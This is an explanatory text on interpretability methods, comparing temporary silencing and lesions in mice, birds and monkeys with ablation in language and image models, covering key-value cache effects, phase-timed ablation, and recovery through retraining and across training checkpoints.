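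The experiment used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice trained to lick when they saw a striped pattern. It measured each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which the mouse's detection rate is halfway between its floor and ceiling. For six sessions, the light silenced V1 on a third of the trials. For another six, the light stayed on for the whole session, about an hour, and was off between sessions. The mice then returned to brief silencing. Recordings from three mice showed that the light reduced firing by 83% when brief and by 76% over 40 continuous minutes. Firing returned to its original level once the light went off.

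Brief silencing severely impaired detection. During persistent silencing the mice recovered, but the preprint is inconsistent about how quickly. The main text reports that their threshold was already indistinguishable from normal on the first full day (p = 0.12). The figure legend gives that p-value for the comparison with silenced trials and reports that the mice were still worse than normal (p < 0.01). Both report that performance on the sixth day was not significantly different from normal.

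When brief silencing resumed, the impairment returned within the same session. By the fourth full session it was about as large as before the recovery (p = 0.44). Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and the default source of information for this task, but that mice can use another source when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

They also considered whether downstream areas might have adjusted during each session and then lost the adjustment overnight, while V1 was active again. In that case, the mice should have started every persistent session badly, but their hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one (p = 0.82).

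The third stage is evidence against a lasting homeostatic adjustment, but not against one that reverts only when V1 is active during the task, because V1 was always silenced during the task in the persistent stage. The silencing was also incomplete. About a quarter of V1's activity remained, and the mice might have learned to use that weaker signal instead of relying on another area.

A lesion removes the remaining signal, and Quintana and colleagues destroyed V1 in seven other mice. The mice's thresholds worsened, then recovered substantially within seven to ten days, so other areas can evidently support much of the performance. The recovery was incomplete, but the mice had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1, and that loss may explain some of the lasting deficit.

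On this account V1 is instructive, meaning that the intact system normally gets its information from there, but not necessary, because the system can manage without it, at least after a few days. The name movers in GPT-2 small seem similar, since they supply most of the intact network's margin but the network does nearly as well when they are removed.

### Compensation within a third of a second

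Animals can also compensate much faster than this. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, trained two monkeys to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Neurons in the visual area MT respond to particular directions of motion. On half of the trials, red light suppressed a small cluster of neurons that all preferred one direction, which should make the monkey choose that direction less often.

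Fetsch and colleagues sorted the trials by how far the recorded activity had fallen and found a reliable bias only when it fell by more than about 45%. On those trials the light had the same effect as a change of 2.1 percentage points in the share of dots moving together. They did not control how strong the suppression was on each trial, so trials with strong suppression might have differed in other ways. As a check, they sorted trials without light in the same way, and natural variation in activity produced a much smaller bias that was not statistically significant.

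The bias also faded with time, on two scales:

| Trials compared | Bias in choices, in percentage points of dot motion |
|---|---|
| First 500 trials of a long session | −3.5 |
| Later trials | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Short displays of the dots | −4.7 |
| Displays longer than about 350 milliseconds | −0.6 (not significant) |

In the ten long sessions, the light reduced neural activity by an average of 28% in the early trials and 40% in the later ones, so it did not become less effective as the session went on. It suppressed the early activity in long displays as much as in short ones, and the monkeys couldn't know in advance how long a display would last. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that downstream areas treat the suppressed signal as unreliable and draw on other neurons, but they describe this as speculative. The difference between short and long displays was only marginally significant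 for choices (p = 0.04), but more clearly significant for a measure of the monkeys' confidence (p = 0.002).

Anyone who tested only long displays late in a session would have concluded that these neurons did not affect the decision. The effect's fading within a display resembles self-repair, because the rest of the system responds during the same trial. Its fading over a session has no equivalent in a frozen network, because it requires the system to change between trials.

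### Reaching the target and setting the dose

An ablation in a network reaches its target far more reliably than a drug or light does in an animal. Otchy and colleagues had to estimate how far muscimol spread from earlier studies and from a dye injected into one rat. In the monkey experiment, the light reduced the activity of mixed groups of neurons by only a third on average. In a network, code can replace exactly one head's activation, as long as the code does what the researcher intends.

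Both muscimol and ablation can remove more than the function under study, even when they affect only the chosen component. Muscimol quietens neurons regardless of what they are doing, and ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including to other tasks. Ablating a single direction within the head's output is more selective, but other computations may use that direction too.

A larger difference is how directly the researcher controls the dose. With a drug, the researcher sets the concentration, which determines the fraction of binding sites occupied. That occupancy affects the cell and eventually the behaviour, and each step can change the shape of the dose-response curve. With an ablation, the researcher sets the activation directly, so there is no uncertainty about how much of the dose reached its target.

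The ablation strength α isn't a good equivalent of occupancy either. At 50% occupancy, half of the receptors are filled, whereas α = 0.5 moves a single component halfway towards its replacement value. Completely ablating half of a group of components is closer to what a drug does, but receptors of the same type are interchangeable and attention heads usually are not. A Hill curve fitted to ablation results therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one fitted to receptor data, even if it fits well.

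### Wash-out, recovery and exact copies

After a temporary blockade, the researcher has to wait for the drug to clear and then check that the animal is back to normal. Otchy and colleagues alternated days of muscimol with days of saline. Light acts faster but can leave an after-effect. In the monkeys, neurons fired in a burst when the light went off abruptly, so in most sessions Fetsch and colleagues dimmed it over 140 milliseconds.

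A frozen network needs no wash-out between runs. Once the researcher removes the ablation, the next run on a fresh input is the same as if the network had never been ablated. Within a single run, however, values computed during the ablation can remain stored and affect later tokens after the component is working again.

The comparison fails most seriously for recovery without training. HVC recovered over hours and days because its neurons changed. In a frozen network, self-repair is complete by the end of each run and doesn't improve with repeated runs, so keeping a component ablated for a week reveals nothing that a single run would not. The contrast between brief and lasting silencing, which was informative in the birds and mice, therefore has no equivalent in a frozen network.

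To restore that contrast, the researcher has to let some of the network's parameters change. Ordinary further training uses new examples and an error signal, so it resembles relearning more than it resembles the birds' spontaneous recovery. A closer match might be to adjust only a few constants so that later components receive their usual average input, which is close to what optimal ablation already does. If the behaviour returned, the ablated component would look permissive.

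Controls are better in networks than in animals, because a researcher can compare the ablated network with an exact intact copy on the same input. Otchy and colleagues mostly had to compare their muscimol rats with lesioned rats from an earlier study.

In both animals and networks, a behaviour can fail because the intervention has disabled a downstream part that the researcher never touched. When Nif stopped sending input, HVC stopped working properly, although it still held the information needed for the song. Neurologists call such remote effects of brain damage diaschisis. Zeroing a head can similarly push later layers outside their normal range. The thalamic cell loss in the V1 mice has no counterpart in a frozen network, whose other components can receive abnormal inputs but can't degenerate.

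### Lesioned brains do adapt

*The Neuroscience Lens*, which compares ablation with lesion studies, gets one of these differences backwards. It says a lesioned biological system "cannot adapt to the damage" and calls the deficit permanent, then says an ablated network never has the chance to recalibrate.

The statement about networks is right if it refers to changes in the weights, but the one about brains is wrong. The birds recovered their songs within two days of losing Nif, and mice regained much of their vision after losing V1. Quintana and colleagues also describe experiments in which mice could perform a whisker task again about two days after researchers destroyed the relevant sensory cortex, this time with the help of practice. Some deficits are permanent, but researchers have to establish that in each case.

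The page's argument also depends on the opposite of its stated claim, because the two systems would not differ in this respect if neither could adapt. Its practical conclusion still holds after this correction, since an ablated network may fail only because it had no opportunity to adjust. Temporary silencing is therefore a better biological comparison for ablating a frozen network than a permanent lesion is. The main weakness of both silencing and ablation is that they can make a permissive component look essential.

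### Why repeating an ablation adds no evidence

Neuroscientists spread blockades over many trials and days, partly to limit compensation. For this reason, the researchers in the mouse study *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* switched on the light in fewer than 20% of trials, and Otchy and colleagues tested rats on muscimol for only ten minutes at a time. Repetition also helps because the animal's attention, thirst and neural activity vary between trials, so an effect that appears on many days is unlikely to be an accident of one moment.

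A frozen network has no such variation. Its output is a fixed function of the input, the weights and the ablation:

output = f(input, weights, ablation)

If all three stay the same, so does the output. Repeating the ablation therefore gives the same number, whether the gap is a second or a month.

Suppose a researcher ablates a head on 50 prompts and repeats the experiment on 20 days. The results file has 1,000 rows but only 50 distinct measurements, because each repeat produces the same results. Treating all the rows as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so a weak effect could appear highly significant.

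If the model samples its words from its predicted probabilities, repeated runs give different texts, and averaging over them improves the estimate of how it behaves, though only for that prompt and that set of weights. Sampling is unnecessary for a single next token, because one run already gives every probability. Hardware can also introduce tiny rounding differences between runs, but these come from the arithmetic and are not evidence about the component.

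Repeating an ablation once is still a useful check on the code, though it doesn't count as replication. If the intact network's output differs before and after the ablation, the software may have failed to restore the component.

A real replication has to change something the claim is meant to generalise over. *The Neuroscience Lens* lists new prompts, other checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), networks trained from different random starting points, and other model families. A claim about one network on one task needs new prompts, preferably some worded differently, while a claim that training tends to produce a certain component needs several independently trained networks. Testing three networks on 1,000 prompts each gives a precise result for each network, but only three independent cases of what training produces.

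### Two kinds of time in a network

A frozen network does not change as time passes, so the timing of an ablation can only mean its position within a run or the stage of training.

Ablating a component at different positions within a run has a parallel in animal experiments. Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, trained mice to push or pull a joystick depending on a vibration in one paw. The vibration lasted a second, and the mice had to wait another second before responding. The researchers used light to silence two motor areas during one phase of the trial at a time. They measured choice by d′, where 0 means guessing.

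| Phase in which both areas were silent | Choice (d′) | Share of trials answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 84% |
| Vibration | 0.5 | No significant change |
| Delay | 0.9 | 86% |
| Response | 1.4 (no significant change) | 39% |

Silencing these areas before the signal to respond made the mice choose wrongly but did not stop them from moving. Silencing them after the signal often stopped the movement, but the choices the mice did make were not significantly worse. Silencing the areas for the whole trial would have mixed the two effects.

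Silencing either area alone impaired the choice during the vibration, but during the delay only silencing both had a significant effect. Morandell and Huber suggest that the two areas are partly redundant by then. But silencing each area alone during the delay produced a weaker, non-significant effect, so each may simply contribute part of the signal.

The lever-pressing rats need motor cortex to learn the sequence but not to perform it afterwards. A network might likewise need a component to learn a behaviour but not to perform it later. Ablating the component after training could not reveal this, because the network would already have learned the behaviour. The researcher would have to remove the component before the network learns the behaviour and train the network without it.

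## Ablation at different times within one run

In a frozen network, a researcher can time an ablation by choosing which tokens the network processes while the component is off. The aim is to find out when the component matters, as in experiments that silence a mouse's motor cortex during one phase of a trial. But a transformer stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them later, so restoring the component doesn't necessarily end the ablation's effects.

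### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases. In the prompt phase, also called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in one pass. In the answer phase, also called decoding, it picks a token, adds it to the text, processes only that token to score candidates for the next one, and repeats.

An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one, and uses the results to weight their value vectors. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model therefore computes them once per layer and stores them in the key-value cache. Apart from the text itself, this cache is all that a standard transformer carries from one token to the next.

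### What outlives the ablation

Suppose a researcher ablates a head in layer 5 while the model processes token 4, then restores it.

1. Layers 1 to 5 store their normal keys and values for token 4, because the head adds its output only after layer 5 has computed its own.
2. From layer 6 upwards, the model computes keys and values from a residual stream that lacks the head's output, and stores these altered entries in the cache.
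3. The model may also pick a different token 5. That word then stays in the text, and it changes the entries for token 5 in every layer.
4. Even if token 5 is the same word as before, layer 6 reads the altered entry for token 4 when the model processes it. This can alter the entries for token 5 from layer 7 upwards, although the head is working again.

Waiting longer does not clear the cache, because an entry stays exactly as the model stored it. Some newer models behave differently. Instead of a growing cache, their recurrent layers keep a matrix of fixed size, which each token scales down with a "forget gate" before adding its own update. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, derives what happens to a change in one of these updates. If later tokens overwrite little of it, then after n tokens

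remaining change ≈ original change × gate₁ × gate₂ × … × gateₙ

If every gate is 0.9, about 35% of the change remains after 10 tokens and 0.5% after 50. Such a layer has something like a wash-out period, which a transformer's cache lacks.

### Three ways to release an ablation

After restoring the component, the researcher can continue the run in three ways:

- *Keep the cache.* The altered entries and the words written during the ablation both remain.
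- *Rebuild the cache from the same text.* The intact model processes the prompt and the words written so far again, so only the words remain.
- *Return to the original prompt.* The intact model starts the answer again, so neither remains.

Take a text of ten tokens, of which 1 to 3 are the prompt. The researcher ablates the layer-5 head while the model processes tokens 4, 5 and 6. Since processing one token determines the next, the ablated model chooses tokens 5, 6 and 7. The researcher then restores the head and measures the logit margin between a right and a wrong choice for token 10. The margins here are invented:

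| Release | Tokens 5 to 7 | Cache above layer 5 | Margin at token 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cache | Written during the ablation | Altered | 0.4 |
| Rebuild the cache | Written during the ablation | Normal for those words | 1.5 |
| Return to the prompt | Written by the intact model | Normal | 2.2 |

The ablation lowered the margin by 1.8. Rebuilding the cache recovered 1.1 of this, which is the part due to stored activations. The other 0.7 came from the words. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, returning to the prompt should exactly reproduce a run without ablation.

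This comparison is hard to interpret if the ablation changes the text so much that the choice no longer arises at token 10. The researcher can avoid this by forcing the ablated model to write the same words as the intact model, so that only the cache differs. In the prompt phase the words are already fixed. Apart from its effect on the first word of the answer, an ablation there can affect later tokens only through the cache.

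### Prompt-phase and answer-phase ablation

In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently varied the phase in which they looked for a subspace and the phase in which they ablated it. They recorded activations at one layer while a model answered questions from several tasks, found the directions along which these activations varied most, and kept those that accounted for a minimum share of the variation in every task. They repeated the search with activations from the last prompt token, then projected each subspace out during one phase only.

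The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The changes are averages over seven multiple-choice tasks, on which the intact model scored 50.8%. Every subspace had 48 dimensions.

| Subspace | Ablated in the answer phase | Ablated in the prompt phase |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the answer phase | −19.5 | +0.7 |
| Found in the prompt phase | +0.2 | +0.6 |
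| Random | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The subspace was therefore important in only one of the two phases. An experimenter who ablated it only while the model read the prompt would have concluded that it did nothing.

The other apparent finding is much less certain: that a subspace found in the prompt phase has no effect on the answer. In two further experiments by Shao and colleagues, ablating that subspace lowered accuracy on most of the multiple-choice tasks about as much as ablating the one found in the answer phase. All the ablations below took place in the answer phase, and the entries are accuracies in percent.

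| Task and experiment | Intact | Answer-phase subspace removed | Prompt-phase subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 48 dimensions | 53.3 | 23.1 | 54.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, 16 dimensions | 55.6 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, 126 dimensions | 55.6 | 23.8 | 20.4 |
| QASC, 48 dimensions | 48.9 | 13.7 | 50.3 |
| QASC, 16 dimensions | 52.6 | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| QASC, 126 dimensions | 52.6 | 18.5 | 20.7 |

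The result with 48 dimensions differs from the results with 16 and with 126, so the number of dimensions can't explain the conflict. The two subspaces did still differ on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model writes out its working. With 126 dimensions, removing the answer-phase subspace cut accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prompt-phase subspace left it at 19.1%.

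A random subspace is also a weak control here, because activations vary much more along the shared directions, so removing those causes a larger disturbance. Shao and colleagues therefore used two controls that removed directions outside the shared set and matched the average squared size of the disturbance. One removed the same number of directions at a higher strength. The other removed more directions at normal strength, and matching a full ablation took 1,843 of the 4,096 available. On CommonsenseQA, the intact model scored 51.7% in this experiment. Accuracy was 21.7% without the shared subspace, 47.8% with the higher-strength control and 54.0% with the control that removed more directions. This is good evidence that the damage depends on which directions are removed.

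### When in the answer the damage happens

Shao and colleagues also restored the removed part at chosen steps. At layer 10 of Llama-2, their ablation turned 449 right multiple-choice answers into wrong ones. Restoring the removed part at only the first step of the answer phase corrected 385 (86%), while inserting a random vector from the same subspace corrected 34. For these short answers, most of the damage evidently happened at the first step. Restoring it at every step corrected all 449, but that just undoes the ablation.

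In longer GSM8K answers, they ablated the subspace during only the early, middle or late third. Accuracy fell in all three cases, most for the middle third, and ablating throughout reduced it to zero. They conclude that the model uses the subspace throughout its reasoning. The late-third result supports this because it shows the subspace still matters near the end. The early-third result is harder to interpret because the ablation leaves altered cache entries and perhaps a wrong intermediate sum in the text, either of which could cause a mistake after the ablation ends. Rebuilding the cache at the end of each third would separate these effects.

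### Hiding a record after the model has read it

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) ablates the cache entries for one passage of text. The model first reads a history of facts and updates. In one case, the history says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien, that Dark Horse Comics employs Mignola, and that Pixar employs Andrew Stanton. A later update changes the creator to Stanton. When asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records, the model should answer Dark Horse Comics.

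Zhou and colleagues hid the old creator record by setting all attention to its tokens to zero, but only once the model began processing the question, after it had read the rest of the history with the record visible. In a second condition, they also rebuilt the cache from the hidden record onwards, so that later tokens never had access to it. All tokens kept their original positions. The table gives accuracy on 600 questions about the earlier facts.

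| Model | Record visible | Hidden late, cache kept | Hidden, later entries rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Rebuilding the later entries shows that the models had been relying on information from the record that was already stored elsewhere in the cache. Late ablation alone therefore understates how much they depend on the record. For Qwen3-32B, hiding the record late lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and rebuilding the later entries lowered it by another 37.

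To check whether the loss came from disturbing the cache in general, Zhou and colleagues removed the hidden entries and moved the later ones up to fill the gap, without recomputing their content. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.2 points. The models could still answer some questions after the rebuild, perhaps because the text offered other clues. In 520 of the 600 cases, the right answer's name still appeared somewhere in the history.

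The information stored in the cache entries helped with one question but interfered with another. On questions about the current facts, rebuilding raised accuracy from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B.

The result also depends on when it is measured. In another task, a later record replaced a number but referred back to the old record for its unit. Hiding the old record increased the preference for the new value over the old one in all eight models, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit. Two Gemma models reached the length limit in 117 of 120 answers. In 103 of those 117, they first gave the complete, correct quantity and then failed to stop, so checking only the start of the answer would have missed the failure.

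### An edit that affects only the next digit

Zhou and colleagues changed access to a whole passage. In an October preprint, *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) made a single edit at one token and traced it through the cache. They gave additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99 to Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

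At layer 43, on the last prompt token, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping activations between two problems swaps the answers. They split it into 9 "readout" directions, which directly affect the scores of the ten digits, and 13 "latent" directions, which do not. Swapping only the readout part made the model write the other problem's first digit 94.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the latent part. The latent part would therefore have seemed fairly unimportant in a test that stopped at the first digit.

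The main test combined parts from two problems whose answers share a first digit, such as 52 and 57. The readout part came from the problem with answer 52, and the latent part from the one with answer 57. The test kept the cache, supplied the shared digit 5 as the next token, and made no further edits. The comparison run took both parts from the problem with answer 52.

| Source of the latent part | Probability of 2 as the next digit | Probability of 7 as the next digit |
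|---|---|---|
| Answer 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| Answer 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |

The digits 2 and 7 stand for the corresponding second digits in each of 1,536 tests. With the mixed edit, the model's top choice was the second digit from the latent part in 77.6% of cases. When the latent part came from an unrelated number with the same first digit, the alternative digit had a probability of 0.020.

The words were identical in every condition, so the edit could have reached the second digit only through cache entries above layer 43. Juan and colleagues' measurements of the readout directions while the model processed the supplied digit fit this explanation. The cosine between the change caused by the edit and the natural difference between the two answers was 0.113 at layer 44 and 0.722 at layer 45 (1 would mean the same direction).

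This is strong evidence that the model had stored information about the second digit before writing the first. It isn't evidence that the latent part is necessary, because a swap supplies a wrong value instead of removing the right one. If the latent part carried no information about the answer, the model might still compute the second digit another way. One could test this by replacing the latent part with its average over many answers, keeping the cache, and checking whether accuracy on the second digit falls to chance.

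### Recovery while the disturbance continues

The self-repair described earlier happens between layers while the model processes a single token. Over a longer answer, a model can also recover by reading what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked the model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and added a direction for an unrelated topic to its residual stream at every token of the answer.

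The model usually went off topic, but in 7.4% of 4,877 answers it broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. In 3.8%, the last attempt was better than the first. None of 7,892 answers without the added direction contained a restart. Four smaller models restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they may omit less explicit recoveries.

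To test what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the undisturbed model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer and let it continue, which amounts to rebuilding the cache from the same text. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with 2 to 3% and about 50% while the disturbance continued. The continuing disturbance therefore makes recovery harder. The results also show that the text alone can trigger a restart, so the model needn't detect anything wrong with its own activations.

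They also asked why the model sometimes stayed on topic after a restart, although the disturbance was still there. For 447 successful restarts, they scored how relevant the text was under three conditions, all with the disturbance on:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written by the undisturbed model | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

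Having on-topic text to read accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the restart or from internal mechanisms that resist the disturbance. Selection may also contribute, because they chose these restarts for having succeeded, while the continuations of the matching text included failures.

Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to restarts. Setting to zero 26 features chosen because they respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and most restarts still occurred without them.

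Scoring only the finished answer after an ablation can miss damage that was obvious halfway through. Explicit recovery was rare in these models, but instructions can make it more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and correct itself if it went off topic, restarts rose to 31.7%.

### Denoising steps in image models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 3 process the whole picture at every denoising step, so a researcher can ablate a component during, say, the first ten steps and restore it for the rest. A standard diffusion model has no cache that carries activations between steps, so the ablation affects later steps only through the partly finished picture. Those steps can still revise any part of the picture, whereas a language model can't revise a word once it has written it.

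Wu and Summa, whose dose curves for attention sinks appeared earlier, found that blocking sinks changed the image but didn't make it match the prompt any less closely. They blocked the sinks throughout generation, so their experiment doesn't show when the change arises. Blocking them only in early or only in late steps could show this, if the comparison image starts from the same noise. Even with windows of equal length, the comparison wouldn't be entirely fair, because the network has more steps left to repair early damage than late damage.

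### Reading a late null result

Timed ablation can show when a component is needed and whether the network stores the component's result, but only if the researcher combines several tests. The table applies only when the behaviour occurs late in the run and either fails or survives.

| Ablate early, keep the cache | Ablate early, rebuild the cache | Ablate late | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
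| Fails | Survives | Survives | The network needs the component early and stores its result in the cache |
| Fails | Fails | Survives | The early ablation changed the words, and the later text depends on them |
| Survives | Survives | Fails | The network needs the component late |
| Survives | Survives | Survives | The component is unnecessary, or having it at either time is enough |

The last row describes an OR gate across time, where the network can either use a stored result or compute it again later. In this case, neither ablation alone will break the behaviour. Ablating the component throughout the run tests whether the network needs it at all.

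If ablating a component late in a run has no effect, that by itself is weak evidence that the component is unnecessary. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small detects that a name has been repeated when the model processes the second "John". Ablating that head only at the last word of the sentence would do nothing, because later heads could still read the stored result. A late ablation also has fewer tokens in which to visibly harm the output. Before calling the component unnecessary, the researcher should ablate it from the first token at which it could contribute and make sure the model isn't using cache entries from an intact run.

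## Ablation, retraining and stages of training

A trained network's weights stay fixed during a single run, so varying the timing of an ablation can only show when the network uses a component. Training changes the weights, which makes three further experiments possible.

| Experiment | Procedure | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Ablate a component of the finished network, measure the damage, then train the network further | Does the network need the component now, and can training replace it? |
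| Checkpoint ablation | Ablate the component in copies of the weights saved during training, and measure the damage at once | Did the network need the component at that stage? |
| Clamping | Hold the component at a fixed value while the network learns | Does the network need the component to learn the behaviour? |

A component can be necessary for learning a task but not for performing it, as motor cortex was for the lever-pressing rats. Conversely, a network might come to depend on a component for a task it could have learned without that component.

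### Networks that recover quickly

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, retrained damaged copies of VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. Each of these layers consists of filters that each respond to one small pattern anywhere in the image. The researchers zeroed 25% of the filters in one of the two layers whose ablation did the most harm, then retrained the network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

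After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the network was within a percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the five best guesses. In one layer, the initial damage varied by up to 30 points between copies, but this made little difference to the recovery. Meyes and colleagues had frozen the layers closer to the input, so the remaining filters in the damaged layer and the layers after it must have adapted.

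They also repeated the cycle, ablating a random 25% of the layer's filters and retraining each time. Because the draws could include filters that were already ablated, each round removed about a quarter of those remaining, and six rounds would leave about 18% (0.75⁶). With about 80% of the filters gone, the retrained network was still within four points of its original accuracy.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used small language models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations. In each model, they ranked the neurons by how differently each one responds to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half, and retrained the model. The table gives F1 for every kind of name, not only places. F1 is a score that combines missed names and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

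| Model and neurons removed | Intact | Pruned | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.453 |

After ablation, DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability, but it regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. Other neurons seem to have taken over the function of the ablated ones. One neuron in layer 5 had responded most strongly to words such as "1970" and "Bronze". After two epochs of retraining, the words it responded to most strongly included "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight epochs they included "Bronze" again.

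Lo and colleagues also report that the concept moved to earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most associated with place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Pruning may account for part of this shift, because it removed more neurons from the last layer than from most others. Earlier layers would therefore have a larger share in a new ranking of the remaining neurons, even if no neuron had learned anything. Ablating the newly top-ranked neurons in the retrained model would show whether they support the recovered behaviour.

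The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did far more harm than removing the place-name neurons, and recovery took longer. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture concepts that matter for the task, but in that case removing them should do less harm. The model also ended well above its original score after the place-name neurons were pruned. It had trained on the task for only three epochs before pruning, so an intact copy might have improved just as much with eight more, and some of the apparent recovery is probably ordinary learning.

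### Damage that retraining did not repair

Chen, Yin and colleagues seem to show the opposite in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026), where "neuron" means a single weight, the strength of one connection. They trained the image classifiers LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 for 50 epochs and ranked all the weights by absolute size. They then zeroed one tenth of the ranking at a time and retrained for 20 epochs. After every update they reset the ablated weights to zero, because the optimiser's momentum can otherwise move a weight that receives no new gradient.

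The networks recovered from losing any tenth of the ranked weights except the top tenth. Within that tenth, the lasting damage in the two ResNets came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. They recovered almost fully from losing the other high-weight bands.

The paper is inconsistent about how much accuracy fell. Its abstract reports accuracy 10 to 20% below the baseline, but in its results section both ResNets fall to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance for ten categories. The controls are also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues ran ten experiments with random ablations but give no separate figures for them, and they describe the damaged networks as "stuck at the random-ablation baseline". If random ablation lowered accuracy to the same level, the damage would not be specific to large weights. They may have meant random guessing, which would fit the ResNet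 results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the largest weights also removes much of the network's capacity, which might explain why it can't recover. Lost capacity seems an unlikely explanation for the narrow band, because networks recovered after losing much larger groups of weights.

A more mundane explanation is that the band contains the scale factors of the normalisation layers. A ResNet multiplies each normalised channel by one of these factors, which usually start at 1 and so are much larger than typical connection weights. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them among about 11 million parameters (0.04%), and ResNet-50 has about 26,600 among 23.5 million (0.11%). If the ranking included them, they would fill the top band. Zeroing them all would stop information about the image from passing through the network, and the resets would make this permanent. This explanation fits the result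 for LeNet-5, which stayed above chance and has no normalisation layers in its standard form. It is still a guess, because the paper's definitions mention only filter weights and biases. Checking which parameters lie in the band would settle it.

Even without this complication, a failure to recover shows only that one training procedure did not repair the network within 20 epochs. A different learning rate or a longer run might have succeeded.

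### Ablating saved checkpoints

Ablating a component in checkpoints saved during training avoids retraining the model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The paper studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measured how much of the variation in people's judgements of whether two uses of a word have related meanings could be predicted from the model's vectors for that word (R², where 1 is perfect).

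They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, and ablated them by zeroing the weights that determine where a head attends. A head ablated this way still passes on information, but it can no longer select tokens by their content. For each target head, they also ablated a control head in the same layer that attended less consistently to the clarifying word.

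In the 14-million-parameter model, ablating the target heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than ablating the controls, which is substantial for a model whose R² only reaches 0.15. One target head mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

The 410-million-parameter model reaches an R² of 0.524. In its final layers, ablating the six target heads did more harm than ablating the controls only at step 1,000 of 143,000, and by the end of training the two were indistinguishable. When Rivière and Trott averaged over all layers and checkpoints, however, ablating the target heads did slightly more harm (0.001). In a footnote, they add that the effect of ablating target heads seemed to increase later in training, but they do not specify the model. The difference between target and control heads therefore disappeared only in the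 final-layer comparison.

The change in those layers may have occurred because other heads learned the same function, because later components became better at compensating within the same run, or because the control heads became more important. Holding later components at their normal values at every checkpoint would test the second explanation, and reporting the control heads' absolute effects would test the third.

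### Comparing one stage with another

The effect of an ablation can also grow during training because the network has become better at its task, so there is more performance to lose. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives an example from a network with 16 heads that learned its task in a sudden transition. It reports how much the loss rose, in nats, when the experimenters zeroed each head. An increase of 1 nat divides the probability of the right answer by e, or about 2.7, on average.

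| Stage | Effect of zeroing one head |
|---|---|
| Before the transition | Less than 0.02 nats for every head |
| During it | 1.41 or 1.72 nats for the most important head, in two versions of the task |
| After it | 3.1 to 3.7 nats for each head in the first layer |

Before the transition, the network could not do the task, so no ablation could reduce its performance much. The tiny effects of early ablation don't show that the heads were irrelevant to learning the task. The paper also warns that zeroing gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which could become a bigger problem as those layers come to depend on the first layer.

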